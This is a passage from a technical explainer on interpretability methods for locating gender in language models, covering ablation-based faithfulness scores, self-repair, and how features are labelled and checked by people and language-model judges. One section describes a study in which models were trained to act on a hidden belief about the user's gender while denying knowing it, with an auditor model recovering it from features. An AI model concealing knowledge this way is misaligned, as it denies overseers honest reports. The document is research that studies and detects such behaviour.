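Despite the name, a low completeness score is good. Arora and colleagues give the ideal scores as 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Measuring completeness can reveal redundancy that faithfulness misses. If either of two components is enough on its own, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other component remains when the circuit is removed.

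Marks and colleagues could eliminate the model's performance on subject–verb agreement by ablating only a few features from their circuits, but they had to ablate hundreds of neurons for the same effect. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because early components tend to respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuits. Excluding the earlier layers from the test would matter a great deal for gender, because ten embedding features carried most of the removable signal in the biography classifier, and such a test would leave them intact.

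### The same circuit with two different scores

Both formulas depend on the replacement value, because it affects m(C) and m(∅). For example, an invented model might have two components, G and P. G's output, g, is 1 when the subject is female and −1 when male. P's output, p, is 1 when a pronoun comes next and 0 otherwise. The preference for *she* is m = 4 × g × p, so G affects the model's output only when a pronoun comes next. A researcher proposes that G alone is the gender circuit and tests that circuit on sentences about women in which a pronoun comes next. The full model scores 4 on these sentences.

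| Replacement for ablated components | g | p | m(∅) | m(G only) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over pronoun sentences, half about women | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Donor sentence about a man | −1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average over ordinary text, with a pronoun next 5% of the time | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The circuit fails completely under zero ablation and passes perfectly under resampling. Mean ablation gives either result, depending on the reference set. None of these scores is a mistake, because which components the circuit needs depends on how the task is defined. G is enough to choose between *she* and *he* once a pronoun is due, but the circuit also needs P if the task includes recognising that a pronoun is due.

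Miller and colleagues found a real case of this in a tiny transformer that they could check against a known program. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are *x*. One connection in the model carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. An earlier benchmark included the connection in the correct circuit, although the three search methods it tested used resampling or approximated it, so all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit required under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

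### Retesting a published circuit

Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores in trained language models also depend on the method as well as the circuit. Zhang and Nanda had earlier compared several ways of replacing activations and measuring the result, and Miller and colleagues tested a wider range. Their main example was the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, who had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name. Ablating connections instead of heads gave the same circuit substantially higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Scores also fell when ablation covered all tokens rather than only those outside the circuit's specified positions. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which defined the circuit as connections at specific tokens,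 had a median score well above 100%.

The circuit's score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right answer above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit scores it higher by 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores for their circuit.

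Averages also hid large differences between prompts. On a few prompts, the recovered share was tens of thousands of percent. A circuit with a good average may therefore overshoot on some sentences and fall short on others. A gender circuit, for example, could exaggerate the preference for *she* after *nurse* and lose it after *librarian*.

### When the better score belongs to the worse circuit

A score that changes with the method could still be useful if it always ranked the better circuit higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither could score higher just by containing more of the model. Four tasks used trained language models with circuits from earlier research, including the name task of Wang and colleagues. Another ten used small models built to contain known computations.

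Each circuit received two scores. The first was its faithfulness on 100 prompts, measured mainly by how closely its output probabilities matched those of the full model. The second, Q, was the share of its answers on 100 different prompts that agreed with the full model's. Q was always measured with resampling, using the same three donors per prompt for every circuit. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score had the lower Q.

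They first made circuits by swapping some of a known circuit's components for others, without any search. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits in the trained models. The rate depended strongly on the replacement value. On Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a year so that it is later than a given one, misranking rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, while choosing at random would have misranked at most half of the pairs. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score under zero ablation was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q.

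Zero ablation is sometimes more reliable than mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared altered circuits for the name task with the original, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%.

They then ran each of four automatic search methods 30 times per task and compared the resulting circuits. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives the misranking rates for the four tasks with trained language models.

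| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss in Q when misranked under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Under resampling, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs. Measuring faithfulness instead by differences in logits (the model's raw scores for tokens) or in probabilities gave similar overall rates.

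Most of these errors led to only small losses, as the last column shows. With 100 prompts and three donors, a one-point difference on a task with one answer per prompt is three answers out of 300, so some of the misranked pairs may differ only by chance. Large losses were more common under zero ablation. Among the altered circuits for the trained models, 12% of the misrankings under resampling led to a loss of at least five points, compared with 65% under zero ablation.

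Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive input from the whole model, but during the test they receive replacement values instead. These values may disrupt one circuit more than another for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least half a point. They then restored some of the intact model's signals at the same locations for both circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one choice of signals to restore made faithfulness score the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

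This shows that replacement signals can determine which circuit in a pair ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that the distortion favours worse circuits in particular, because all 100 pairs started out misranked and the researchers tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, counting a success if any of them worked. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show whether restoration corrects errors or merely reshuffles close rankings. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals can also contain information the circuit would not have computed on its own.

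Q has a further limit as a measure because it uses resampling. Faithfulness measured by resampling therefore involves the same kind of intervention as Q, and differs only in the prompts and in how the outputs are compared. With zero ablation the intervention differs too, so some of the rise on Greater-Than is a disagreement between two altered versions of the model. If Q had used zero ablation, resampling might have looked worse. Q also measures only answers, and a circuit can give the right answers through a different mechanism. On one task, completing the documentation of a Python function, even the circuit from earlier research agreed with the full model on only 34% of answers. These objections don't undermine the finding that the same pairs of circuits change order when the replacement value changes.

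Large differences can survive a change of ablation method. Arora and colleagues repeated part of their comparison of neurons and SAE features using zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The neurons inside the MLP block still gave the smallest circuits, and their preferred scoring method still did better than integrated gradients. The hundredfold gap in circuit size between these inner neurons and MLP outputs was much wider than the one or two points separating many of the circuits in Geng and colleagues' misranked pairs.

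### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead because other components may compensate for the one removed. This is called self-repair, and backup heads are one form of it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Ablating a layer often lowered the score of the model's top answer by less than the layer had directly contributed to it. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less.

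Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the output − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in many late heads across several models. It was usually partial, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, researchers cannot correct for self-repair by multiplying every effect by a fixed factor.

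Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from a rescaling step that involves no other head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its output, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges the remainder by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. When Rushing and Nanda used zero ablation, they found cases in which the rescaling alone raised the correct token's score after they removed a head that had supported it.

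This effect is smaller in studies of gender that compare *she* with *he*, because the rescaling multiplies the difference between the two scores, which is usually much smaller than either score. If the difference is 2 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, removing the head leaves 1.5, which the rescaling changes to 1.02 × 1.5 = 1.53. The measured effect is then 0.47, close to the true contribution of 0.5. The comparison does not correct for other heads that compensate for the ablated one.

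Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related process in models with no components removed. In five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3, OLMo and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has written. The correction grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. Suppose one layer adds 1.0 to the preference for *she* and the next subtracts 0.3 in response. Ablating the first layer also removes the correction, so the preference falls by only 0.7. Rushing and Nanda's formula would give a self-repair of 0.3, although no component has taken over the first layer's function. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the model used in many early gender studies, so effects measured in it may not be comparable with those in newer models.

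Through self-repair, backup components outside a circuit can worsen its completeness score, but they cannot affect its faithfulness score. When a researcher removes the circuit to test completeness, these components can restore some of the behaviour, even if they do nothing in the intact model. The faithfulness test removes them along with everything else outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their circuit. A gender circuit built the same way would include heads that could supply a pronoun's gender but normally do not.

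### A defence of mean ablation

Because of these problems, a researcher might prefer a stricter method than mean ablation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) considered one in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but used mean ablation and explain why. They trained small models on Python code, fixing most of the weights at zero so that each neuron had few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They replaced the activation of each ablated node with its average over the whole training distribution.

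Causal scrubbing is the stricter method. A researcher must be able to replace any supposedly irrelevant activation with any value it takes on ordinary text, and to swap any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully meet this standard and that even the first requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

They argue that mean ablation is still informative. Replacing activations with their averages can put the model in an unusual state, but this should hurt performance far more often than it helps, so a circuit that performs well is unlikely to do so because of the ablation. In the reverse test, they removed the small circuit and left the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance.

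Their other argument is that resampling between matched prompts can miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name differs from pair to pair but is the same in both prompts of a pair. Swapping activations within a pair therefore never disturbs the components that copy the name, although the model needs them to find the answer. In early experiments, matched prompts made good scores easier to achieve, but the circuits looked unsatisfactory. Resampling between "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The brother is nice, isn't" would also miss part of the circuit. Both prompts call for a pronoun, so the circuit would omit a component that only detects the need for one.

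This is a good argument for averages over broad text, but it does not cover every kind of mean ablation. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammatical structure to leave out the kind of general processing that Gao and colleagues wanted to include. The argument about damage also concerns a single circuit's score. If unusual states harm one circuit more than another, both scores may be too low and may also rank the circuits in the wrong order. Geng and colleagues found many such reversals under mean ablation, although their averages came from prompts for the same task rather than broad text.

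### What carries over to gender

Most of this evidence comes from tasks about names, years, facts and code, so the misranking rates do not estimate how often researchers choose the wrong gender circuit, and the 30% figure for rescaling cannot be applied to a gender head. The dependence on the replacement value does apply to gender, because it follows from the formulas whatever m measures. *GKnow* also shows it directly, since replacing components with zeros and replacing them with averages did different amounts of damage to factual gender.

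In an earlier result on Gemma, zeroing 43 features seemed to push the biography classifier's scores towards one profession. Mean ablation, which replaces features with their averages instead of zero, might have avoided much of this shift without retraining the classifier's head. The head is linear, so mean-ablating features in the layer it reads would leave its average score unchanged.

In the translation study, zeroing the selected heads turned many feminine translations masculine. The heads may have carried the pronoun's gender, or they may have added a constant that makes feminine forms more likely whatever the pronoun. The comparison with random heads is evidence against general damage, but it does not rule out a constant specific to the selected heads. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over equal numbers of *he* and *she* sentences would keep any such constant and remove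 only the difference between the two pronouns.

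## Labelling features by looking at them

Scores and ablations do not show what a component represents, so researchers usually read the text on which it is most active and name it accordingly. Marks and colleagues inspected features in this way to choose the 55 they ablated from the biography classifier. Even if every score is correct, a circuit without these names is a list of numbered features, and nobody could say that it has anything to do with gender.

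### What an inspector sees

Someone inspecting a feature usually sees the passages on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes, as on Neuronpedia. In an early version of their paper, Marks and colleagues describe taking the passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and shading each token by how active the feature was. To find the promoted tokens, they ablated the feature and listed the tokens whose probabilities changed most.

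The inspector uses this evidence to judge what the feature represents and whether that is relevant to the task. Relevance depends on the task as well as the feature. For example, a feature for female pronouns is irrelevant to a person's profession but essential for choosing between *he* and *she*.

Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe SAE features and neurons in this way, and to rate how interpretable each one was from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings. The last two columns cover the 30 components with the largest estimated effects on each task.

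| | Random | Subject–verb agreement | Biography classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

The biography features probably scored so high because many of them respond to gendered pronouns or names, which are easy to spot. But the ratings measure how clear a pattern seemed to the annotator, not whether the description was right.

Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT with neurons as a comparison, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them by inspection. One neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on tokens in sentences with capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether this neuron would help identify gender or profession, so they had no basis for deciding whether to ablate it.

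### One feature, three names

Suppose a feature's top passages all come from profiles of female nurses, such as "She trained as a nurse in Leeds", and the feature promotes *née*, *husband* and *midwife*. An inspector could reasonably label it "she", "women's biographies" or "nursing".

| Name | Relevant to profession? | Decision | Cost if the name is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | no | ablate | the classifier loses evidence about nursing |
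| "women's biographies" | probably not | probably ablate | the classifier loses evidence about nursing |
| "nursing" | yes | keep | the classifier can still use gender |

Inspectors could disagree about the middle name. Every text in the dataset is a biography, so the only useful information in a feature for women's biographies is that the person is a woman, which is a reason to ablate it. But biographies are mostly about careers, and an inspector might keep the feature for that reason.

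Keeping a gender feature by mistake can do more harm to the classifier than ablating a nursing feature by mistake. The classifier can usually use other evidence of nursing, especially after retraining. But if a gender feature remains, retraining may make the problem worse, because gender still predicts every label in the training data. Someone who only wants a fairer classifier should therefore ablate features when in doubt. This is bad advice for someone who wants to know where the model encodes gender, because each doubtful feature ablated as "gender" may add a false location to the list.

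Marks and colleagues hedged their labels. They write that the feature for women's biographies that they ablated "probably" contributes to the classifier's preference for gender, and that the nursing feature that they kept "probably" relates to profession. But the decision to ablate or keep a feature is binary, so it doesn't reflect how uncertain the label is.

### How the evidence can mislead

An inspector sees only the strongest activations, which may be unlike the rest. Suppose the feature from the last example responds to both female pronouns and nursing, and that its activations add up when the two occur together. These figures are invented:

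| Active token | Activation | Number in the text sample |
|---|---|---|
| *she* or *her* in a passage about nursing | 7 | 20 |
| *she* or *her* anywhere else | 4 | 2,000 |
| a nursing word with no female pronoun nearby | 3 | 100 |

The five passages on which the feature is most active all come from the first row, so they all mention a female nurse. That row accounts for less than 1% of the tokens on which the feature is active, while 94% are female pronouns in passages unrelated to nursing. "She" is the best single label for this feature, but the top five passages fit "nursing" just as well. A few passages from the middle of the activation range would have shown which label was better.

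The choice of text can also mislead an inspector. In the biographies used to train the classifier, every nurse is a woman. If an inspector took passages only from these biographies, a pure nursing feature would be active only in texts about women, and a pure pronoun feature only in texts about nurses. General text such as the Pile avoids this problem because it also contains male nurses and women in other jobs. But a feature may behave differently in biographies than in the web pages and program code that an inspector sees there.

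In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, and found that a neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a quite different one in another. They traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and advised researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. They studied neurons and combinations of neurons, before the current use of SAEs, but researchers still name features by looking at the passages that activate them most.

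A feature's inputs and effects can also suggest different labels. If a feature is active on *nurse* and promotes *she*, an inspector could label it "nursing" based on its inputs or "gender" based on its effects. For the biography classifier, even the promoted tokens are indirect evidence, because they show how the feature affects Pythia's next-word prediction, not how it affects the classifier's head.

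Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, provide some evidence that a label describing where a feature is active may be a poor guide to what the feature does. They strengthened ten SAE features of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was writing. The features had existing labels, such as one for references to JSON objects in programming, and a language model rated how well the text matched each label. The SAE features scored 0.42 on average, compared with 0.78 for directions that an AI agent had built from example sentences about the same concepts. The low score could also have other causes, such as a feature that captures only part of its concept.

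### A language model as the judge

Inspecting features by hand is slow, so Karvonen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark. For each feature, they gave Claude the five most strongly activating passages from a sample of 10,000 web texts and the five tokens the feature promoted most. They asked it to summarise both, briefly discuss its decision, and then score how closely the feature was related to each concept on a list that included gender and several professions.

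| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | most of the passages and promoted tokens are clearly related to the concept |
| 3 | about half are directly related |
| 2 | some are directly related and others distantly |
| 1 | no passage is directly related, but single tokens may be distantly related |
| 0 | nothing is related, even distantly |

The prompt also contained scored examples. In one, the feature is active on words about radio and television, and the sample answer gives it 4 for *filmmaker* and 0 for everything else. One of the two passages is about a female news executive, so the example discourages the judge from scoring a feature as gendered just because a woman appears in the text. But it also encourages a loose standard for relatedness, because the list has no entry for broadcasting and the 4 goes to the nearest concept.

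Karvonen and colleagues noticed that the judge often gave 0 to features that were related to a concept, so they counted any score of 1 or more as related. This lower threshold reduces the number of related features that are missed, but it also means that a feature can count as gender-related even if none of its passages is directly about gender. They do not report how many features were wrongly counted as related because of it.

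They also describe the filter in two ways that would lead to different ablations. In one, the judge picks out features related to the unwanted concept, here gender. In the other, it picks out features unrelated to the wanted concept, here profession. Suppose a nursing feature scores 4 for *nurse* and 1 for gender because the judge associates nursing with women. The first rule would ablate the feature and the second would keep it. For a comma feature that scores 0 on everything, the first rule would keep it and the second would ablate it.

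To improve the prompt, Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand, looked at where the judge disagreed with them, and revised the wording. They then measured the remaining agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. After the revisions, kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Karvonen and colleagues regard anything above 0.4 as reasonable.

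They do not report the counts behind these figures, and very different counts can give the same kappa. Here are two invented sets of yes-or-no decisions on 60 features:

| | Gender features common | Gender features rare |
|---|---|---|
| Human and judge both say gender | 12 | 3 |
| Only the human says gender | 12 | 3 |
| Only the judge says gender | 3 | 3 |
| Neither says gender | 33 | 51 |
| Observed agreement | 75% | 90% |
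| Chance agreement | 55% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In the middle column, the human labels 24 of the 60 features "gender" (40%) and the judge labels 15 (25%). By chance, they would agree on "gender" for 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of the features and on "not gender" for 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%, or 55% in total. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.44.

For a claim about where gender is encoded, the most important number is the share of the judge's gender labels that are wrong. The human rejects three of the judge's 15 gender labels (20%) in the middle column and three of six (50%) in the last. A kappa of 0.44 is compatible with either error rate.

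The published kappas are probably also a little too high, because Karvonen and colleagues seem to have measured them on the examples they used to revise the prompt. They are also imprecise. With the counts in the middle column, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, so the judge may not be worse at gender than at profession. Karvonen and colleagues also don't report how well two people agree on the same features. If people also reach only about 0.44, the low agreement is due more to the question than to the judge.

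### Why good debiasing does not confirm the labels

A less biased classifier does not prove that the labels are right. Karvonen and colleagues scored each SAE by how much of the classifier's bias an ablation removed, once with the judge's filter, which relies on the labels, and once without it. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81 across SAEs, so an SAE that did well with the filter usually did well without it.

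Successful debiasing is evidence for the labels only if it would have been less likely with wrong ones. Suppose that debiasing works 90% of the time when the labels are right and 80% when they are wrong. Someone who starts with 50% confidence in the labels and then sees the debiasing work should raise that confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or only 53%. These percentages are invented, but the correlation suggests that the real situation is similar, with most of the success due to the attribution scores and the quality of the SAE.

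The judge could still be useful despite this correlation. If the filter had raised every SAE's score by the same amount, it would have helped, but the correlation would have been 1. The labels also have some indirect support. When Karvonen and colleagues selected features by their attribution scores for a separate probe, trained to predict the unwanted signal, the judge rated most of these features interpretable. The two methods therefore tended to pick similar features, although the judge's low bar made agreement more likely.

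A related test shows more directly that features can score well without being meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of several classes, ablated the features that mattered most to one probe, and checked whether that probe lost more accuracy than the others. Without the judge, even an SAE with random weights did fairly well. They suspect this was because it had about 9,000 features active at once, far more than the 2,304 dimensions of the activations it was decomposing. Because the SAE was untrained, its features had no learned meaning for a label to describe. This is the best argument for keeping the judge, who can reject features with no recognisable pattern, but it also shows that a good score does not validate a label.

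### Prompts that invite gender and prompts that demand it

The wording of a prompt could also affect how often a judge finds gender. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) use two prompts with very different standards in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained some versions of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer every question as if the user were a woman, and others as if the user were a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess that gender from the labels of 200 SAE features active on the user's first-person pronouns.

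The first prompt tells the auditor to keep only features with strong and explicit signs of gender, such as pronouns, gendered names and titles, and to leave out anything doubtful. The second tells it to look for anything related to gender in the remaining labels, including stereotypically gendered topics and interests, and then to answer "male" or "female". If the auditor followed each prompt to the letter, it would probably treat the three names from earlier like this:

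| Label | Strict prompt | Broad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "she" | gendered | gendered |
| "women's biographies" | gendered | gendered |
| "nursing" | not gendered | gendered, as a stereotype |

A researcher who counted gender features with the broad prompt would therefore find more than one who used the strict prompt, and many of the extra features would concern stereotypes. Either count could be reasonable, depending on whether the researcher wants to study only factual gender or stereotypes as well, but the two counts would not be comparable.

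Cywiński and colleagues wrote both prompts to help an auditor uncover a secret, not to label features neutrally, and they knew there was a gender to find. The broad prompt does not allow the answer "neither". They also used the prompts one after the other, so the auditor never saw a "nursing" label under the broad prompt if the strict one had already removed it. They did not give the same features to both prompts and compare the results.

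Balasubramanian and Feizi came closer to such a comparison when they repeated the gender task. With a filter that kept only explicitly gendered labels, guesses based on SAE features were right 72% of the time. Without the filter, accuracy fell to chance. The vaguer labels may have misled the guesser, or they may only have made the useful ones harder to find. Cywiński and colleagues say they filter only to shorten the list, because their small auditor did poorly when given more than about 50 labels at once. The filter matters a great deal for guessing gender, but the result doesn't show that broad wording makes a judge see gender where there is none.

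### When the original label is wrong

In both of these studies, the language model read existing labels, so it could not correct a label that misdescribed its feature. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found many such labels while studying something else. They trained language models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the descriptions with the labels on Neuronpedia, which another language model had written from passages on which each feature was active. GPT-4.1-mini scored the similarity between each description and its label from 0 to 1.

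The researchers then went through 100 descriptions with a score of 0 to find out what had gone wrong.

| Cause of the zero score | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| the original label was vague or wrong | 43.5% |
| the new description was wrong | about 27% |
| the feature was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| the judge was wrong to give 0 | 11% |

In one case, a feature was active on phrases such as *rather than* and *not*. The original label described it as technical language about computational or algorithmic processes. The trained model described it as phrases that express comparisons or contrasts. This description was much better, but it scored 0 because it did not match the original label.

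The 43.5% figure covers only cases in which the two descriptions disagreed completely, where at least one is likely to be bad, so it is not the share of all labels that are poor. If 10% of all descriptions had scored 0, for instance, the poor labels found this way would be about 4% of all features. The true share could be higher than such a calculation suggests, because the trained models had learned from the same kind of label. Where they had learned its mistakes, the two descriptions would agree and the error would go unnoticed.

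The breakdown also depends on the researchers' judgement. They were assessing the errors of a model they had trained, which looks better if the original labels are to blame, and they do not mention hiding the source of each description. The similarity judge was also imperfect, matching a person's preference in 64 of 100 pairs of descriptions. Li and colleagues report 81.25% agreement because they give partial credit for near misses. The two preferences were direct opposites in only three pairs.

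None of this gives an error rate for gender labels. A label such as "female pronouns" is probably more reliable than average, because the pattern is easy to recognise. Features for stereotypes are more likely to be mislabelled, because an inspector has to decide whether passages about nurses, kindness or fashion are linked by gender or only by their subject.

### Which biases researchers have measured

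Only one of these biases, the effect of the text sample, has been shown directly, by Bolukbasi and colleagues for BERT. The kappas of Karvonen and colleagues measure how much a judge and a person disagree, but don't indicate which of them is biased or in which direction. Li and colleagues found poor labels and gave examples, but did not show how common such labels are.

Marks and colleagues describe two further biases without measuring them. They noticed that their annotators often labelled features by topic and overlooked grammar, for example by writing "text about politics" for a feature that was active on plural nouns. The same could easily happen with gender. If the top passages for the grammatical-case neuron that Veloso and Schütze found happened to be about women, an annotator might well label it "women". Marks and colleagues also write that their choice of annotators must have influenced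 the ratings, because they recruited them from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They suggest that a broader group would probably have disagreed more.

Inspectors may find gender because they expect it. The people who judged the biography features knew that gender was the unwanted signal, and Karvonen and colleagues put gender on their judge's list of concepts. Researchers could easily measure the effect of this knowledge by showing the same features to two groups of inspectors, telling only one group that the study is about gender, and comparing how often each group uses a gendered label. They could run the same test with two versions of a judge's prompt. None of these studies ran either test, so expectation may plausibly inflate the number of gender features, but this is untested. Karvonen and colleagues noticed only the opposite tendency in their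 judge, which missed features related to the concepts on its list.

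## Testing whether a label is right

Inspection alone does not test everything that a label such as "female pronouns" implies. If the label is right, the feature should be active on *she* and *her* in text the inspector never saw, and inactive on everything else. If the label also describes the feature's effect on the model's output, changing the feature should change which pronouns the model produces. Most tests check only when the feature is active, because a language model can do this easily for thousands of features.

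### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the oldest of the three common tests, a language model reads the label and guesses how active the feature is on every token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the guesses, g, and the true activations, a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²)

The sums run over all tokens, and ā and ḡ are averages. Take the sentence "The nurse said that she was late" and a feature that is active only on *she*. Given the label "female pronouns", the model should guess activity on *she* alone, for a correlation of 1. Given "words associated with women", it would probably guess equal activity on *nurse* and *she*, for a correlation of 0.65. Given "nurses", it would guess activity on *nurse* instead, for a correlation of −0.17.

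Detection and fuzzing need only yes-or-no answers from the scorer, the language model doing the test. A 2024 post by EleutherAI, a research group whose software many of these tests use, describes both. In detection, the scorer reads the label and some whole passages, and judges whether each passage activates the feature. EleutherAI used 50 active passages for each feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random inactive ones.

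In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether all the marked tokens fit the label. The prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives "male pronouns" as a sample label. Fuzzing can distinguish between labels that detection cannot. If every active passage mentions a nurse and uses the word *she*, a scorer doing detection would accept the passages under either "nursing" or "female pronouns". A scorer doing fuzzing would reject "nursing" if only *she* were marked.

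Researchers usually score the yes-or-no answers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct items accepted + share of incorrect items rejected)

In detection, the scorer should answer yes for the passages on which the feature is active. A scorer that always answered yes would get 50 of EleutherAI's 70 passages right, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

### Testing "female pronouns" on 160 sentences

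A single score does not show how a label fails. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat the label as a classifier and measure two kinds of error:

precision = (label predicts activity and feature is active) / (label predicts activity)

recall = (label predicts activity and feature is active) / (feature is active)

A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. Suppose a researcher tests "female pronouns" on 160 sentences, with these invented results:

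| Sentences with | Number | Label predicts activity | Feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| *she* or *her* | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| *he* or *him* | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| a woman's name, no pronoun | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| a nurse, no name or pronoun | 40 | 0 | 6 |

The label predicts activity on 40 sentences, and the feature is active on 34 of them, so precision is 34/40 = 0.85. The feature is active on 60 sentences altogether, so recall is 34/60 = 0.57. The researcher can compare other labels on the same sentences:

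| Label | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "female pronouns" | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| "female pronouns and women's names" | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| "words associated with women" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The second label has the best balanced accuracy, but it could still be wrong. The test sentences include no men's names, so the feature might respond to names of any gender. Testing it on forty sentences about men called John or Gary would show whether it does.

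The figures also depend on the mix of sentences. If the test had 10 sentences about women's names instead of 40, and the feature were active on five of them, the recall of "female pronouns" would rise to 0.76. In an ordinary detection test, the inactive passages are random, so few would mention a nurse or a woman's name, and "words associated with women" would look much more precise than it does here.

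*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests labels on near misses. A language model writes some sentences that fit the label and others that fall just outside it. A label passes if the feature is active on at least 80% of the first group and inactive on at least 80% of the second. If the researcher treats the other 120 sentences as near misses, "female pronouns" narrowly fails, because the feature is active on 85% of the sentences that fit the label but inactive on only 78% of the near misses.

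There may be a pattern in the six sentences with *she* or *her* on which the feature is inactive. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of the words a general feature would otherwise represent. For example, a feature for words starting with S may be inactive on *short* because another feature already represents that word. If all six sentences contain *her*, the right label may be "*she*", and another feature may represent *her*.

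Huang and colleagues applied their test to labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels were among the best, with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The labels' average precision was only 0.64 and their average recall 0.50. One neuron, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on *themselves* in one sentence but not on *herself* in another.

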